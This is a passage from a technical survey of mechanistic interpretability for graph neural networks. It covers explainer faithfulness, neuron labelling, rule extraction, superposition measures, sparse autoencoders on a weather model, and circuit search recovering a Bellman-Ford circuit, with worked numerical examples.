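He, Rafiey and colleagues showed that GNNExplainer often does little more than follow the sign of the edge gradients, which measure how the output changes when an edge gets slightly stronger. They used a task from Faber and colleagues in which a network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Suppose a node has three red, one blue and two grey neighbours. The gradients are positive for the red edges, negative for the blue edge and zero for the grey ones. GNNExplainer keeps the red edges and drops the rest, so the user cannot tell that the blue neighbour counted against the prediction and the grey ones were irrelevant.

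On this task, simply keeping the edges with positive gradients gave almost the same masks (cosine similarity 0.998). The similarity was 0.85 for a four-layer network on the infection task. Running GNNExplainer again with "blue" as the target revealed the negative evidence. The proof by He, Rafiey and colleagues assumes that a gradient keeps its sign as the edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, which was usually true when networks labelled nodes but almost never when they labelled whole graphs.

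An explanation can also reproduce the prediction without being informative. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) studies networks that produce their own explanations and calls some of those explanations "trivial" because they only have to lead to the same prediction. In the made-up nitro classifier, a single carbon atom reproduces the answer "no nitro group" for any molecule without such a group, but it doesn't show why the answer is correct.

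According to Di Mauro and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that different measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, and in 2026 constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) applied several explainers to a network used in particle physics, and none reached high enough fidelity for its subgraphs to count as representative. Di Mauro and colleagues also found that restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave only weakly correlated rankings.

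### From evidence to mechanism

If a small subgraph passes both fidelity tests under a clearly stated kind of removal, that is good evidence that the prediction for this graph depends on that subgraph. Several methods try to generalize from such results. Ying and colleagues aligned the explanations for many members of a class and took the median of their edges. For mutagenic molecules, this produced a nitro group. Lu and colleagues measured how often each small graph pattern occurs across a dataset and whether its frequency tracks the network's confidence. Other researchers extract logical rules from whole models.

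Even a pattern shared by many explanations doesn't specify the computation. An analyst who knows that the nitro classifier's answer for nitromethane depends on the nitrogen and both oxygens can't tell from that alone whether the network would respond to a nitrogen with one oxygen, or to a carbon with two. The detector's weights and bias show that it would respond to neither.

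## Neurons and directions that detect graph patterns

An analyst has to look at a graph network's hidden neurons to find out how it uses the atoms that an input subgraph explanation selects. The circuits researchers studied hidden neurons in InceptionV1, and in 2022 Xuanyuan and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to do so in graph networks.

### Matching neurons to logical descriptions

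Xuanyuan and colleagues describe a neuron by a yes-or-no property of nodes. They start with simple properties, such as being a nitrogen, being next to a nitrogen or having more than a certain number of neighbours. A program then joins these with "and", "or" and "not". There are too many long combinations to try, so the program uses a beam search, which keeps only the best few combinations at each length and extends those.

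To score a description, let A be the set of nodes that fit it and B the set of nodes where the neuron's value exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \times \frac{\text{sum of the neuron's values over } A \cap B}{\text{sum of its values over all nodes}}$$

The first factor measures how well the two sets overlap. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that the description covers. The program averages the score over all graphs and uses the threshold that gives the best result.

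For example, nitroethane without its hydrogens is a nitro group attached to a chain of two carbons. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 at the nitrogen and both oxygens, 1 at the carbon bonded to the nitrogen, and 0 at the other carbon.

| Description | Best threshold | Overlap | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, or oxygen next to nitrogen | 2 | 3/3 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Next to nitrogen | 0.5 | 3/4 | 7/10 | 0.53 |
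| Oxygen | 2 | 2/3 | 6/10 | 0.40 |

Xuanyuan and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on four datasets: MUTAG, PROTEINS, Reddit-Binary and IMDB-Binary. In Reddit-Binary, the nodes are users and the task is to distinguish question-and-answer threads from discussions. In IMDB-Binary, the nodes are actors and the task is to distinguish action films from romances. The Reddit-Binary network had three GCN layers, and the others had three GIN layers each.

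| Dataset | Neuron | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0 | Carbon rings |
| MUTAG | 11 | Nitro groups |
| MUTAG | 22 | Atoms outside both carbon rings and nitro groups |
| Reddit-Binary | 51 | A few users replying to many others |
| Reddit-Binary | 46 | Users more than one step from a very active user |
| IMDB-Binary | 21 | Actors with at most seven neighbours (favours action) |
| IMDB-Binary | 12 | Actors with at most five neighbours (favours romance) |

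These numbers come from the 2022 preprint. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2023, the nitro detector is neuron 50 and has a score of 0.93.

Many neurons in the IMDB-Binary network had a perfect score of 1, so the number of neighbours describes them exactly. The label "carbon ring" is less certain, because a three-layer network of this kind can confuse rings with long carbon chains. Neuron 0 may appear to detect rings only because MUTAG has few such chains.

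### Redundant neurons and longer training

At least three neurons in the MUTAG network detected nitro groups, though their descriptions differed slightly. Ablating one neuron is therefore a poor test of its importance, because the other detectors can compensate. Xuanyuan and colleagues instead measured how differently a neuron contributes to the two classes. If its pooled value is 2 and its weights to the two classes are 1.5 and −1.5, it contributes 3 and −3, and the variance of these contributions is 9. If both weights are 1.5, the variance is 0, because the neuron raises both scores equally. Some neurons in the IMDB-Binary network are close to this second case. They detect actors with many neighbours and have positive weights for both romance and action.

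On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the most important neurons typically scored around 0.5, so the logical descriptions fit them only moderately well. Longer training also lowered the scores. Two MUTAG networks, trained for 100 and 400 passes over the data, had considerably different scores but the same test accuracy. In networks with ten layers, the average score fell from layer to layer.

One explanation is that neurons become harder to understand with training, and another is that they learn properties outside the search's starting list of simple properties. A neuron that has hardly been trained might also score well simply because adding up the neighbours' atom types already gives some information about which atoms are next to a nitrogen. Running the search on untrained networks would show how much of the score comes from message passing alone.

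The study labels neurons and uses the weights that connect the last layer to the classes, but it doesn't trace the weights between hidden layers. It therefore doesn't show how neuron 11 comes to detect nitro groups, or even whether the detection takes one layer or two.

### Turning a network into rules

Some methods combine the activity of several neurons into explicit rules for each class. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, do this in four steps:

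1. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, finds the final-layer neurons and thresholds that best predict the network's answer.
2. For each node, the program records which of these neurons exceed their thresholds, along with the shape of the node's neighbourhood. Each combination becomes a predicate, which is true of a graph if at least one node matches it.
3. A second decision tree predicts the network's answer from the predicates. Its branches are the rules.
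4. Further trees describe the predicates in terms of input features, such as the type of the central atom.

A small worked example with five graphs yields the rule that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours, and to class 0 otherwise.

Geng and colleagues object that earlier methods measured the accuracy of their rules on abstract concepts and then illustrated each concept with a subgraph that might not represent it. They test the final rules directly, by counting how often the rules select exactly one class and that class is the one the network predicted. The average gives more weight to graphs from the rarer class. They compared their method with GLGExplainer, by Azzolin and colleagues, and GraphTrail, by Armgaan and colleagues:

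| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (planted patterns) | 82.7% | 79.8% | 31.1% |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 85.3% | 50.0% | No rules found |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4% | 65.9% | 39.0% |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 73.8% | 60.0% | 9.6% |
| IMDB-Binary | 74.2% | 35.4% | 0.0% |

If both classes count equally, a method that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GraphTrail appears to have done this on BBBP, where none of its subgraphs was a valid chemical fragment. LogicXGNN does much better on these datasets, but it reached only 59.7% on a large set of Twitch networks, which neither of the other methods could process within 12 hours. Geng and colleagues report the best result across several tree depths, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

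The planted patterns allow a stricter check. In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three patterns: a house, a wheel and a grid. LogicXGNN recovered this whole rule when its tree was ten levels deep.

Rules that predict a network's answers may not describe how it computes them. LogicXGNN reads only the final layer, and it takes the shape of each neighbourhood from the input graph, not from the network's activations. A rule can therefore include a shape that correlates with the network's answer but that the network doesn't use.

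### Measuring overlap between directions

Both methods start from individual neurons. If features share neurons, the analyst needs directions instead, and Pertl and colleagues studied how these overlap in graph networks. They found directions in two ways:

- For a property of nodes or graphs, they trained a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the neurons' values and predicts whether the property is present. The weights, scaled to length 1, are the direction.
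- For a class of graphs, they averaged the pooled vectors of all graphs that belong only to that class.

They then computed a superposition index, which divides the number of features the network has learned by the number of dimensions those features effectively use:

$$SI = \frac{k}{\text{EffRank}}, \quad \text{EffRank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, and the $p_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the directions, scaled so that they add up to 1. (For class averages, they first subtract the mean of all the classes.)

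| Directions | Scaled singular values | Effective rank | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Two with a cosine of 0.9 | 0.81, 0.19 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Three in a plane, 120 degrees apart | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

An index above 1 means that features share dimensions. Pertl and colleagues call any such sharing superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the word only when there are more features than dimensions, which is true of the last row but not the second.

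### How width affects overlap

Each graph in the first dataset, PAIRWISE, is a chain of 20 nodes. Most nodes have one of 16 types and the rest have none. A graph belongs to class 5, for example, if two neighbouring nodes both have type 5. Every graph has the same shape, so any overlap must come from the node types.

Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer. As the layer got wider, overlap first fell, then rose at a width of around 16, and then fell again. They suggest that extra width lets the network spread existing features further apart, which reduces overlap, but also lets it learn new ones, which increases overlap. Near 16, where there is one dimension per class, the network uses the extra width mainly to learn new features. Once it has learned them all, more width only reduces the overlap.

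At large widths, the directions for whole graphs were almost as far apart as possible, but the directions for nodes often overlapped about as much as random ones, or more. An analyst who looked only at the pooled vectors would therefore underestimate the overlap in the layers below.

In some runs, the pooled vectors occupied fewer dimensions than there were features, so features had to share dimensions however wide the layer was. One cause was the final ReLU, which sets a neuron to zero on every graph if its input is always negative. Replacing it with a version that lets small negative values through kept more dimensions in use.

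### Four cycles in sixteen dimensions

The second dataset, CONJUNCTION, tests patterns in how nodes are connected. One label requires a triangle and a hexagon, and the other requires a square and a pentagon. Each node's only input is its number of neighbours. Pertl and colleagues trained each type of network 250 times, with three layers of 16 neurons, and used probes to find a direction for each of the four cycle lengths.

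The four features usually didn't have separate directions, although 16 dimensions have ample room for them. The table shows how often at least one pair had an absolute cosine above 0.9, meaning the two directions were within 26 degrees of pointing the same way or opposite ways. The average absolute cosine between random directions in 16 dimensions is about 0.2.

| Network | Pooling | Directions for nodes | Directions for whole graphs |
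|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Max | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Max | 63.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Max | 41.2% | 9.2% |

The pairs that overlapped most often were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Many of the networks were still very accurate, so failure to learn the task doesn't fully explain the overlap.

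Pertl and colleagues emphasise that max pooling reduces overlap between node directions. Max pooling keeps only a neuron's largest value, so a single neuron can't indicate both a triangle and a hexagon, which favours using separate neurons. But the type of network affected overlap much more than the pooling did. The researchers attribute this to the GCN's averaging, which smooths out differences between nodes, whereas each GIN layer contains a small neural network that can separate them again.

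The probes may account for some of the overlap. A probe counted if its AUC was at least 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two weak probes could point the same way because both pick up something general, such as whether a node is in any cycle.

### What a "triangle direction" tracks

Standard message passing can't recognise a cycle as such, so these directions must depend on something that occurs with cycles in this dataset. The way Pertl and colleagues built the graphs suggests what it could be. Each cycle has one anchor node, where all its side paths and bridges to other cycles attach. Every graph has at least two cycles, so each anchor has at least three neighbours, while every other node in a cycle has exactly two.

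A node could therefore reveal the length of its cycle by its distance from the anchor in each direction. A three-layer network sees only three steps:

| Cycle | Steps to the anchor, going each way round | Visible within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Square | 1 and 3, or 2 and 2 | 1 and 3, or 2 and 2 |
| Pentagon | 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | Only 1, or 2 and 3 |
| Hexagon | 1 and 5, 2 and 4, or 3 and 3 | Only 1, only 2, or 3 and 3 |

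The "triangle direction" might then mean "a node with many neighbours is one step away in one direction and two steps away in the other". This is an inference from the construction, which Pertl and colleagues did not test. This interpretation would also help explain why pentagons and hexagons overlap. In both, the two nodes beside the anchor receive information from it in only one direction, so the network can't distinguish the two shapes if the anchors have the same surroundings.

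Pertl and colleagues offer a different explanation, that detectors for similar cycle lengths rely on many of the same short walks that return to their starting node. But a standard layer adds up all walks of a given length without separating those that return from those that end at another node with the same number of neighbours.

One could test whether the trained probe relies on distance from an anchor by applying it to triangles whose side paths and bridges are spread over all three corners. If it does, it should often miss these triangles; if it still finds them, it must use some other cue. One could also apply the probe to an open path in which two nodes with two neighbours each lie between two anchors. When the path's surroundings match those of a triangle out to three steps, the network must give the path and the triangle the same values, so the probe would falsely detect a triangle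 in the path.

### Sparse autoencoders on molecules and weather

Probes find only the properties that a researcher thought to label. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026), for example, used linear probes to recover atomic charges and measures of bond strength from MACE, a message-passing model of materials. This shows that the information is present in the model. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it can find features that researchers didn't expect.

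Much of this work on molecules uses language models instead of graph networks. These models read SMILES strings, which represent a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) maps the features of one such model to atoms and larger chemical groups. But autoencoder features can be only slightly better than neurons. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), a probe on autoencoder features detected seven of ten chemical groups better than a probe on neurons, but its F1 score (1 for a perfect detector) was at most about 0.04 higher. Both probes could combine many units, so the neuron probe could find a direction without the autoencoder.

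MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's graph network for weather forecasting. GraphCast passes messages 16 times over a mesh of 40,962 nodes that covers the globe, with 512 numbers at each node. One autoencoder, trained on the vectors from the eighth round, had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at a node.

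One feature, number 3243, followed tropical cyclones in all major ocean basins. Used alone as a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, so 0.48 is a substantial result, though far from perfect. This comparison favours the autoencoder more than the comparison for chemical groups did, because a single neuron can't represent a direction spread over many neurons.

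To test whether the feature responded only to something that accompanies cyclones, such as rotating air, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Increasing it strengthened the predicted storm, and reducing it weakened the storm. For moderate changes, wind and pressure stayed in the balance that physics requires around a hurricane, but with a 50% increase the storm grew out of control. The feature therefore affects the forecast, but the physical balance could be partly due to later layers correcting the change.

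Two other features appeared to follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast doesn't receive as input, but the evidence is only a correlation. An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also found features with daily and yearly cycles, so a seasonal pattern alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything. The features from the trained model looked more closely related to weather, but MacMillan and Ouellette judged this by eye.

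Some features track the structure of the mesh instead of the weather. GraphCast's mesh comes from repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and it keeps the long connections from the early stages. The oldest nodes therefore have more neighbours and longer connections, and some features are active mainly at such nodes. As with the anchors in CONJUNCTION, a feature can reflect how a node is connected when the analyst is looking for something else.

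The autoencoder covered only the vectors at GraphCast's nodes, although the model also passes information between rounds through vectors on its edges. MacMillan and Ouellette treat the cyclone feature as one part of a circuit that future work would map by tracing the earlier features and weather inputs that activate it.

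## Circuit search inside graph networks

Xuanyuan and colleagues found a nitro detector but did not trace the weights that build it, and MacMillan and Ouellette left the circuit around their cyclone feature to future work. MINAR, a toolbox by He and colleagues, searches graph networks for complete circuits from inputs to outputs. They knew of no earlier work that applied automatic circuit search to graph networks. MINAR adapts attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing internal values with those from a corrupted input.

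### One score for each connection

MINAR's circuits contain one copy of each neuron, shared by all nodes, and each edge is a single weight. But a neuron has a different value at every node, so attribution patching gives each connection one score per node. For an input graph with $n$ nodes and its corrupted version, MINAR averages these scores:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \Delta_i(v)\, g_j(v)$$

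Here $\Delta_i(v)$ is neuron $i$'s value at node $v$ on the corrupted graph minus its value on the original graph. The gradient $g_j(v)$ measures how a small increase in neuron $j$'s input would change the loss between the two outputs at $v$. MINAR then averages over many pairs of graphs and takes the absolute value. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at the three nodes of one graph average 0.3. If the average for a second graph is 0.5, the connection's final score is 0.4.

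The corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the original, and only the numbers attached to them differ, so that every internal value the network computes on one graph has a counterpart on the other.

The highest-scoring connections may not connect to one another. Suppose a hidden neuron's connection to the output scores 5, its connections from inputs $a$ and $b$ score 1 and 0.5, and many connections elsewhere score 2. Keeping only the top few connections would leave this neuron without any input. MINAR instead takes the highest-scoring connection that isn't yet in the circuit and, of all the paths from an input to an output that pass through it, adds the one with the largest total score. In this example, that path runs from $a$ through the neuron to the output. MINAR repeats this K times, and the result is always a connected network that can run on its own.

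He and colleagues also tried two simpler scores. One is the size of the weight, and the other is the weight gradient, which measures how much the loss between the two outputs changes when the weight changes slightly. Neither is well defined for most language model circuits, where one edge stands for a large group of weights.

### Bellman-Ford and the smallest possible network

A search method is easiest to test on a network whose circuit is known in advance. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out what that circuit should be for a network that computes shortest paths.

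The Bellman-Ford algorithm computes the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node. The source starts at 0 and all other nodes start at a large number, such as 1,000. In each step, every node $v$ updates its distance:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv})$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, at a distance of 0. Suppose a source S has an edge of length 2 to A and one of length 7 to B, and an edge of length 3 joins A and B.

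| Step | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the second step, B finds the shorter route through A, of length 2 + 3 = 5.

This update is already a form of message passing that aggregates by taking the minimum. Nerem and colleagues studied a network with two message-passing layers, one for each step of the algorithm. In each layer, a small network processes each neighbour's values and the edge length, the layer takes the minimum over the neighbours, and a second small network updates the node. Each small network has two layers of weights.

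This network can carry out two steps exactly with ten nonzero weights. In each message-passing layer, two weights add the neighbour's distance to the edge length in one neuron, and a third passes on the sum. After the layer takes the minimum, two more weights carry the result through the update.

The weights don't all have to equal 1. If the first layer multiplies both distances and edge lengths by 0.5, the nodes in the example store 0, 1 and 3.5 instead of 0, 2 and 7. The second layer can double the stored values before adding the edge lengths, so B still gets min(0 + 7, 2 + 3, 7 + 0) = 5. The neurons' values should therefore be proportional to distances, but not necessarily equal to them.

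Nerem and colleagues proved that a network with a low enough training loss must use this solution. Their loss is the average error plus a penalty η for every nonzero weight or bias. The proof works in three steps:

1. The training set consists of a few small graphs that no network can solve with fewer than ten nonzero weights. One graph requires at least one nonzero weight in each of the four layers of the update networks. Another requires both message-passing layers to combine distances with edge lengths, which takes six more.
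2. An eleventh weight would add η to the loss. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, and ε is smaller than η, the network can have only ten.
3. With so few weights, only values close to those of Bellman-Ford give accurate answers on the training graphs.

The network's relative error on a new graph of any size is then at most Mε, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem requires ε to be less than 1/(20M) for this network, so the error is below 5%.

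Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, because a count doesn't change gradually. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this works, but the trained network came close to the sparse solution. Its test error was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. They also ran each network three times in a row to compute six steps. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

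### The ten-edge circuit

He and colleagues trained the same kind of network on graphs with at most six nodes and tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. For the corrupted inputs, they set all edge lengths to zero and swapped the starting values, so that the source had 1,000 and every other node had 0. MINAR found the circuit that Nerem and colleagues had predicted, which has ten of the network's 18,240 connections.

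| Version of the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Ten-edge circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | 21,871 |

The circuit is therefore sufficient, and slightly more accurate than the full network. It is also necessary, but the size of the last figure means little because the loss sums |1 − true distance/predicted distance| over the nodes within two steps of the source. If the true distance is 5 and the network predicts 0.01, that node alone adds 499 to the loss.

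None of the circuits found in InceptionV1 could be checked against a proof in this way. But this graph network was also easy to search. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten edges, probably because the L1 penalty had shrunk most of the others. Only the weight gradient missed the smallest circuit, finding one with 12 edges. The experiment shows that MINAR can recover the right circuit, but not that attribution patching is better than looking for large weights.

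Four more networks with different starting weights developed functionally identical circuits, each made of different neurons. This is a clear case of a circuit recurring, including its weights, though the task and the penalty allowed few other solutions.

An earlier version of the experiment required more work to interpret. There, a node did not count as its own neighbour, so the update network had to compare the best distance through a neighbour, $x_{nbr}$, with the node's existing distance, $x_{self}$. MINAR found a 17-edge circuit, and He and colleagues worked out from its weights that it computes

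$$\min(x_{nbr}, x_{self}) = x_{nbr} - \text{ReLU}(x_{nbr} - x_{self})$$

For distances of 7 and 4, this gives 7 − 3 = 4, and for 3 and 4 it gives 3 − 0 = 3. One neuron computes the difference with nearly opposite weights, 0.5905 and −0.6102, and the next layer subtracts a rescaled version of the result. As with the curve circuit, the weights make sense once an analyst knows what each neuron represents. But the features here are distances, not detectors of graph patterns.

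### Pruning after the network already works

The full network was accurate on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data. The ten weights of the final circuit did not work on their own until about pass 3,000. MINAR found larger circuits in between:

| Passes through the data | Edges in the circuit | Circuit's test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
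| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

He and colleagues compare this with other research in which networks first formed circuits that memorised examples or used poor rules of thumb, then discarded them. Here the extra connections were a necessary part of the working circuit, which further training condensed.

The L1 penalty favours merging parallel paths because a single path can produce the same output with a smaller sum of weights. For example, a path with two weights of 1 passes a value on unchanged, and its weights add up to 2. Two parallel paths that each carry half the value need four weights of about 0.71, which add up to 2.83.

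An analyst who studied the network after 1,000 passes would have found a correct circuit seven times as large as necessary, and could not have told from the test results that further training would produce a simpler one. In the MUTAG networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied, however, neurons fitted their logical descriptions less well after longer training, so the penalty is probably more important than the extra time.

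### Reachability computed from path length

He and colleagues trained another network to predict both the shortest distance and whether a node is reachable from the source. Breadth-first search finds the reachable nodes by marking the source with a 1 and spreading the mark to its neighbours, then to their neighbours. The network received this mark as an extra input, so it could have learned this method.

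It didn't. MINAR found a circuit with 11 of the 18,432 connections, almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The reachability output is simply

$$2.6463 - 0.2927\,h$$

where $h$ is the value of a neuron that represents the shortest distance. A positive output means "reachable", so the cutoff is at $h$ = 2.6463/0.2927 ≈ 9.04. If $h$ is 8, the output is 0.30 and the node counts as reachable. Nodes that no path reaches keep a very large distance, so their output is far below zero.

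The full network classified reachability perfectly on the test graphs, and the circuit alone was right 98.3% of the time. Without the circuit, accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same score as labeling every node reachable. He and colleagues point out that even this large and varied test set could not reveal the shortcut.

The formula suggests a test using long edges. If the edges are long enough to push $h$ above 9.04, the network should classify a node as unreachable even when a single edge joins it to the source. This is an inference from the published weights, and the edge length required depends on the scale at which $h$ represents distance. He and colleagues did not report such a test.

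Transformers can also learn shortcuts for a similar task. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer could learn a proper algorithm when any two nodes of a training graph were at most three steps apart. When the limit was four steps, one layer could not handle some of the graphs, and the model began to use a heuristic for them.

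### Seven algorithms in one network

The second case study has no proven answer. He and colleagues trained one network on seven textbook graph problems, using graphs of up to 16 nodes. Each problem has its own input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer graph network that runs repeatedly and takes the maximum over neighbours.

| Task | What the network predicts | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
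|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Each node's predecessor in the search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | Each node's predecessor in the search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra | Each node's predecessor on the shortest path | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | Each node's predecessor on the shortest path | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Prim | Each node's predecessor in the shortest network joining all nodes | 81.2% | 48.2% |
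| Articulation points | Nodes whose removal splits the graph | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | Edges whose removal splits the graph | 78.7% | 88.2% |

The shared part has 99,712 connections. To find a circuit for each task, He and colleagues set all input features to zero in the corrupted graphs. They then measured necessity and sufficiency with positive and negative fidelity, this time removing parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

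Their printed formulas contain a mistake. They subtract from 1 the share of nodes whose answers *differ* from the full network's, but the stated meaning requires the share whose answers are *equal*. The correct form, from the GraphFramEx framework of Amara and colleagues, is

$$Fid^+ = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v = \Phi_v^{\setminus C}\}, \quad Fid^- = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v = \Phi_v^{C}\}$$

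Here $|V|$ is the number of nodes, $\Phi_v$ is the full network's prediction at node $v$, $\Phi_v^{\setminus C}$ is the prediction without the circuit, and $\Phi_v^C$ is the prediction from the circuit alone. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the predictions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose removing a circuit changes 12 of 16 predictions, and the circuit alone reproduces 14. Then $Fid^+$ is 0.75, $Fid^-$ is 0.125, and the combined score (the harmonic mean of $Fid^+$ and 1 − $Fid^-$) is 0.81. The printed version would give this good circuit only 0.17.

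On most tasks, attribution patching, its integrated-gradients variant and the weight gradient found better circuits than ranking weights by size. The weight gradient, which had done worst on the Bellman-Ford network, often matched or beat both forms of attribution patching. The two case studies therefore don't show that patching is worth the extra complexity in graph networks.

He and colleagues next compared circuits that each contained the 500 highest-scoring connections, less than 1% of the graph. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the total size of their shared weights by the total size of all weights in either circuit. For example, if the shared weights have sizes 3 and 1, and each circuit also has one weight of its own with size 2, the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5.

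The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. He and colleagues expected this, because the first three algorithms use edge lengths and the standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges use depth-first search. They suggest that shared circuits could explain why training on related tasks together can help a network.

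Some of this overlap has a simpler explanation, because Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford are different procedures but here have the same kinds of input and the same target output. The three tasks with edge lengths also use the same corruption, so the search could find parts that only read in those lengths. One could remove the connections shared by Prim and Dijkstra and check whether both tasks fail while breadth-first search still works. He and colleagues did not explain what the neurons in these circuits compute, so the shared parts do not establish a shared algorithm.

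### Effects that cancel between nodes

MINAR averages a connection's scores over nodes and graphs before taking the absolute value, so opposite scores can cancel. A connection that scores +0.8 at one node and −0.8 at another averages 0, the same as a connection with no effect. This could happen when a connection moves the output towards its corrupted value at some nodes and away from it at others. The expanded weights into a boundary detector in InceptionV1 cancelled similarly.

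This problem follows from the formula, but He and colleagues do not report a case of it, and it evidently did not hide the Bellman-Ford circuit. Averaging the absolute values instead would give 0.8 in the example, and MINAR allows other ways of combining the scores. The weight gradient has the same weakness, because all nodes share the weight and their contributions are added before the absolute value is taken.

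### Structure that stays fixed

The corrupted graph keeps every node and edge, so the search never directly tests the effect of structure. Suppose a network sums over neighbours and one of its neurons counts them. At a node with three neighbours, this neuron has the value 3 on both the original and the corrupted graph, so its change $\Delta$ is zero. Its outgoing connections then score zero even if the answer depends entirely on this count. They could enter the circuit only as part of a path that MINAR adds for another connection.

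The seven-task network takes a maximum, so it can't count neighbours this way. For articulation points and bridges, its only input features are the nodes' positions in a list. Setting these to zero gives all nodes the same starting values. Because the network takes a maximum, all nodes that have a neighbour then keep identical values whatever the shape of the graph. The corruption hides the graph's structure from the network without changing the graph. This is again an inference from the design. The comparison can show which connections matter when structural information becomes available, but it can't isolate the effect of a particular bridge.

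He and colleagues acknowledge that one could also change the graph's structure, especially for these two tasks, which depend only on structure. A hexagon and two triangles on the same six nodes would make a useful pair for a network that can distinguish them. The values at the nodes would still have counterparts, but messages along the changed edges would not, so the score would need a rule for those messages. Some patterns in molecules are easier to remove. For example, changing both oxygens of a nitro group to carbons removes the pattern without changing the bonds.

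MINAR also doesn't identify what the neurons in a circuit detect. This was easy to work out for the Bellman-Ford network because the algorithm was already known. For a network trained on molecules, researchers would have to combine the search with a method for labelling neurons, then check whether the weights build larger graph patterns out of smaller ones.

### Attention Graphs

In a graph transformer, every node can take information from every other node, using weights computed by attention. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, traced how information flows between the input nodes of such models. They average the attention weights of the heads in each layer, then multiply the resulting tables from successive layers:

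$$A = A_2 A_1$$

For example, suppose that in the second layer node 1 gives half its attention to node 2, and in the first layer node 2 gives 80% of its attention to node 3. If node 1 has no other route to node 3, its indirect attention to node 3 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The combined table $A$ is the Attention Graph. To compare it with the input graph, El and colleagues kept only the entries above a threshold as edges.

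They trained models with one or two layers on seven datasets of scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages. One type of model is biased towards nodes that are close together in the input graph, while another is not. The thresholded graphs from models with this bias matched the input graph moderately to well (F1 between 28% and 86%), while F1 for the models without it stayed below 4% on every dataset.

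The models without the preference had F1 scores of 0.13% to 0.38%, which is close to chance. In Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, about 0.14% of possible pairs have an edge, so choosing the right number of pairs at random would give an F1 of about 0.14%. The formula for these models doesn't use the edges, so they could recover an edge only from the contents of the two papers it connects.

The two types of model had similar accuracy on datasets where connected nodes tend to belong to different classes, but their attention patterns were very different. Nodes mostly attended to themselves in models with the preference, while in models without it, a few "reference nodes" received attention from all the others. El and colleagues hypothesise that these models classify a node by comparing it with the reference nodes. One could test this by checking whether accuracy falls more after removing the reference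 nodes than after removing other nodes.

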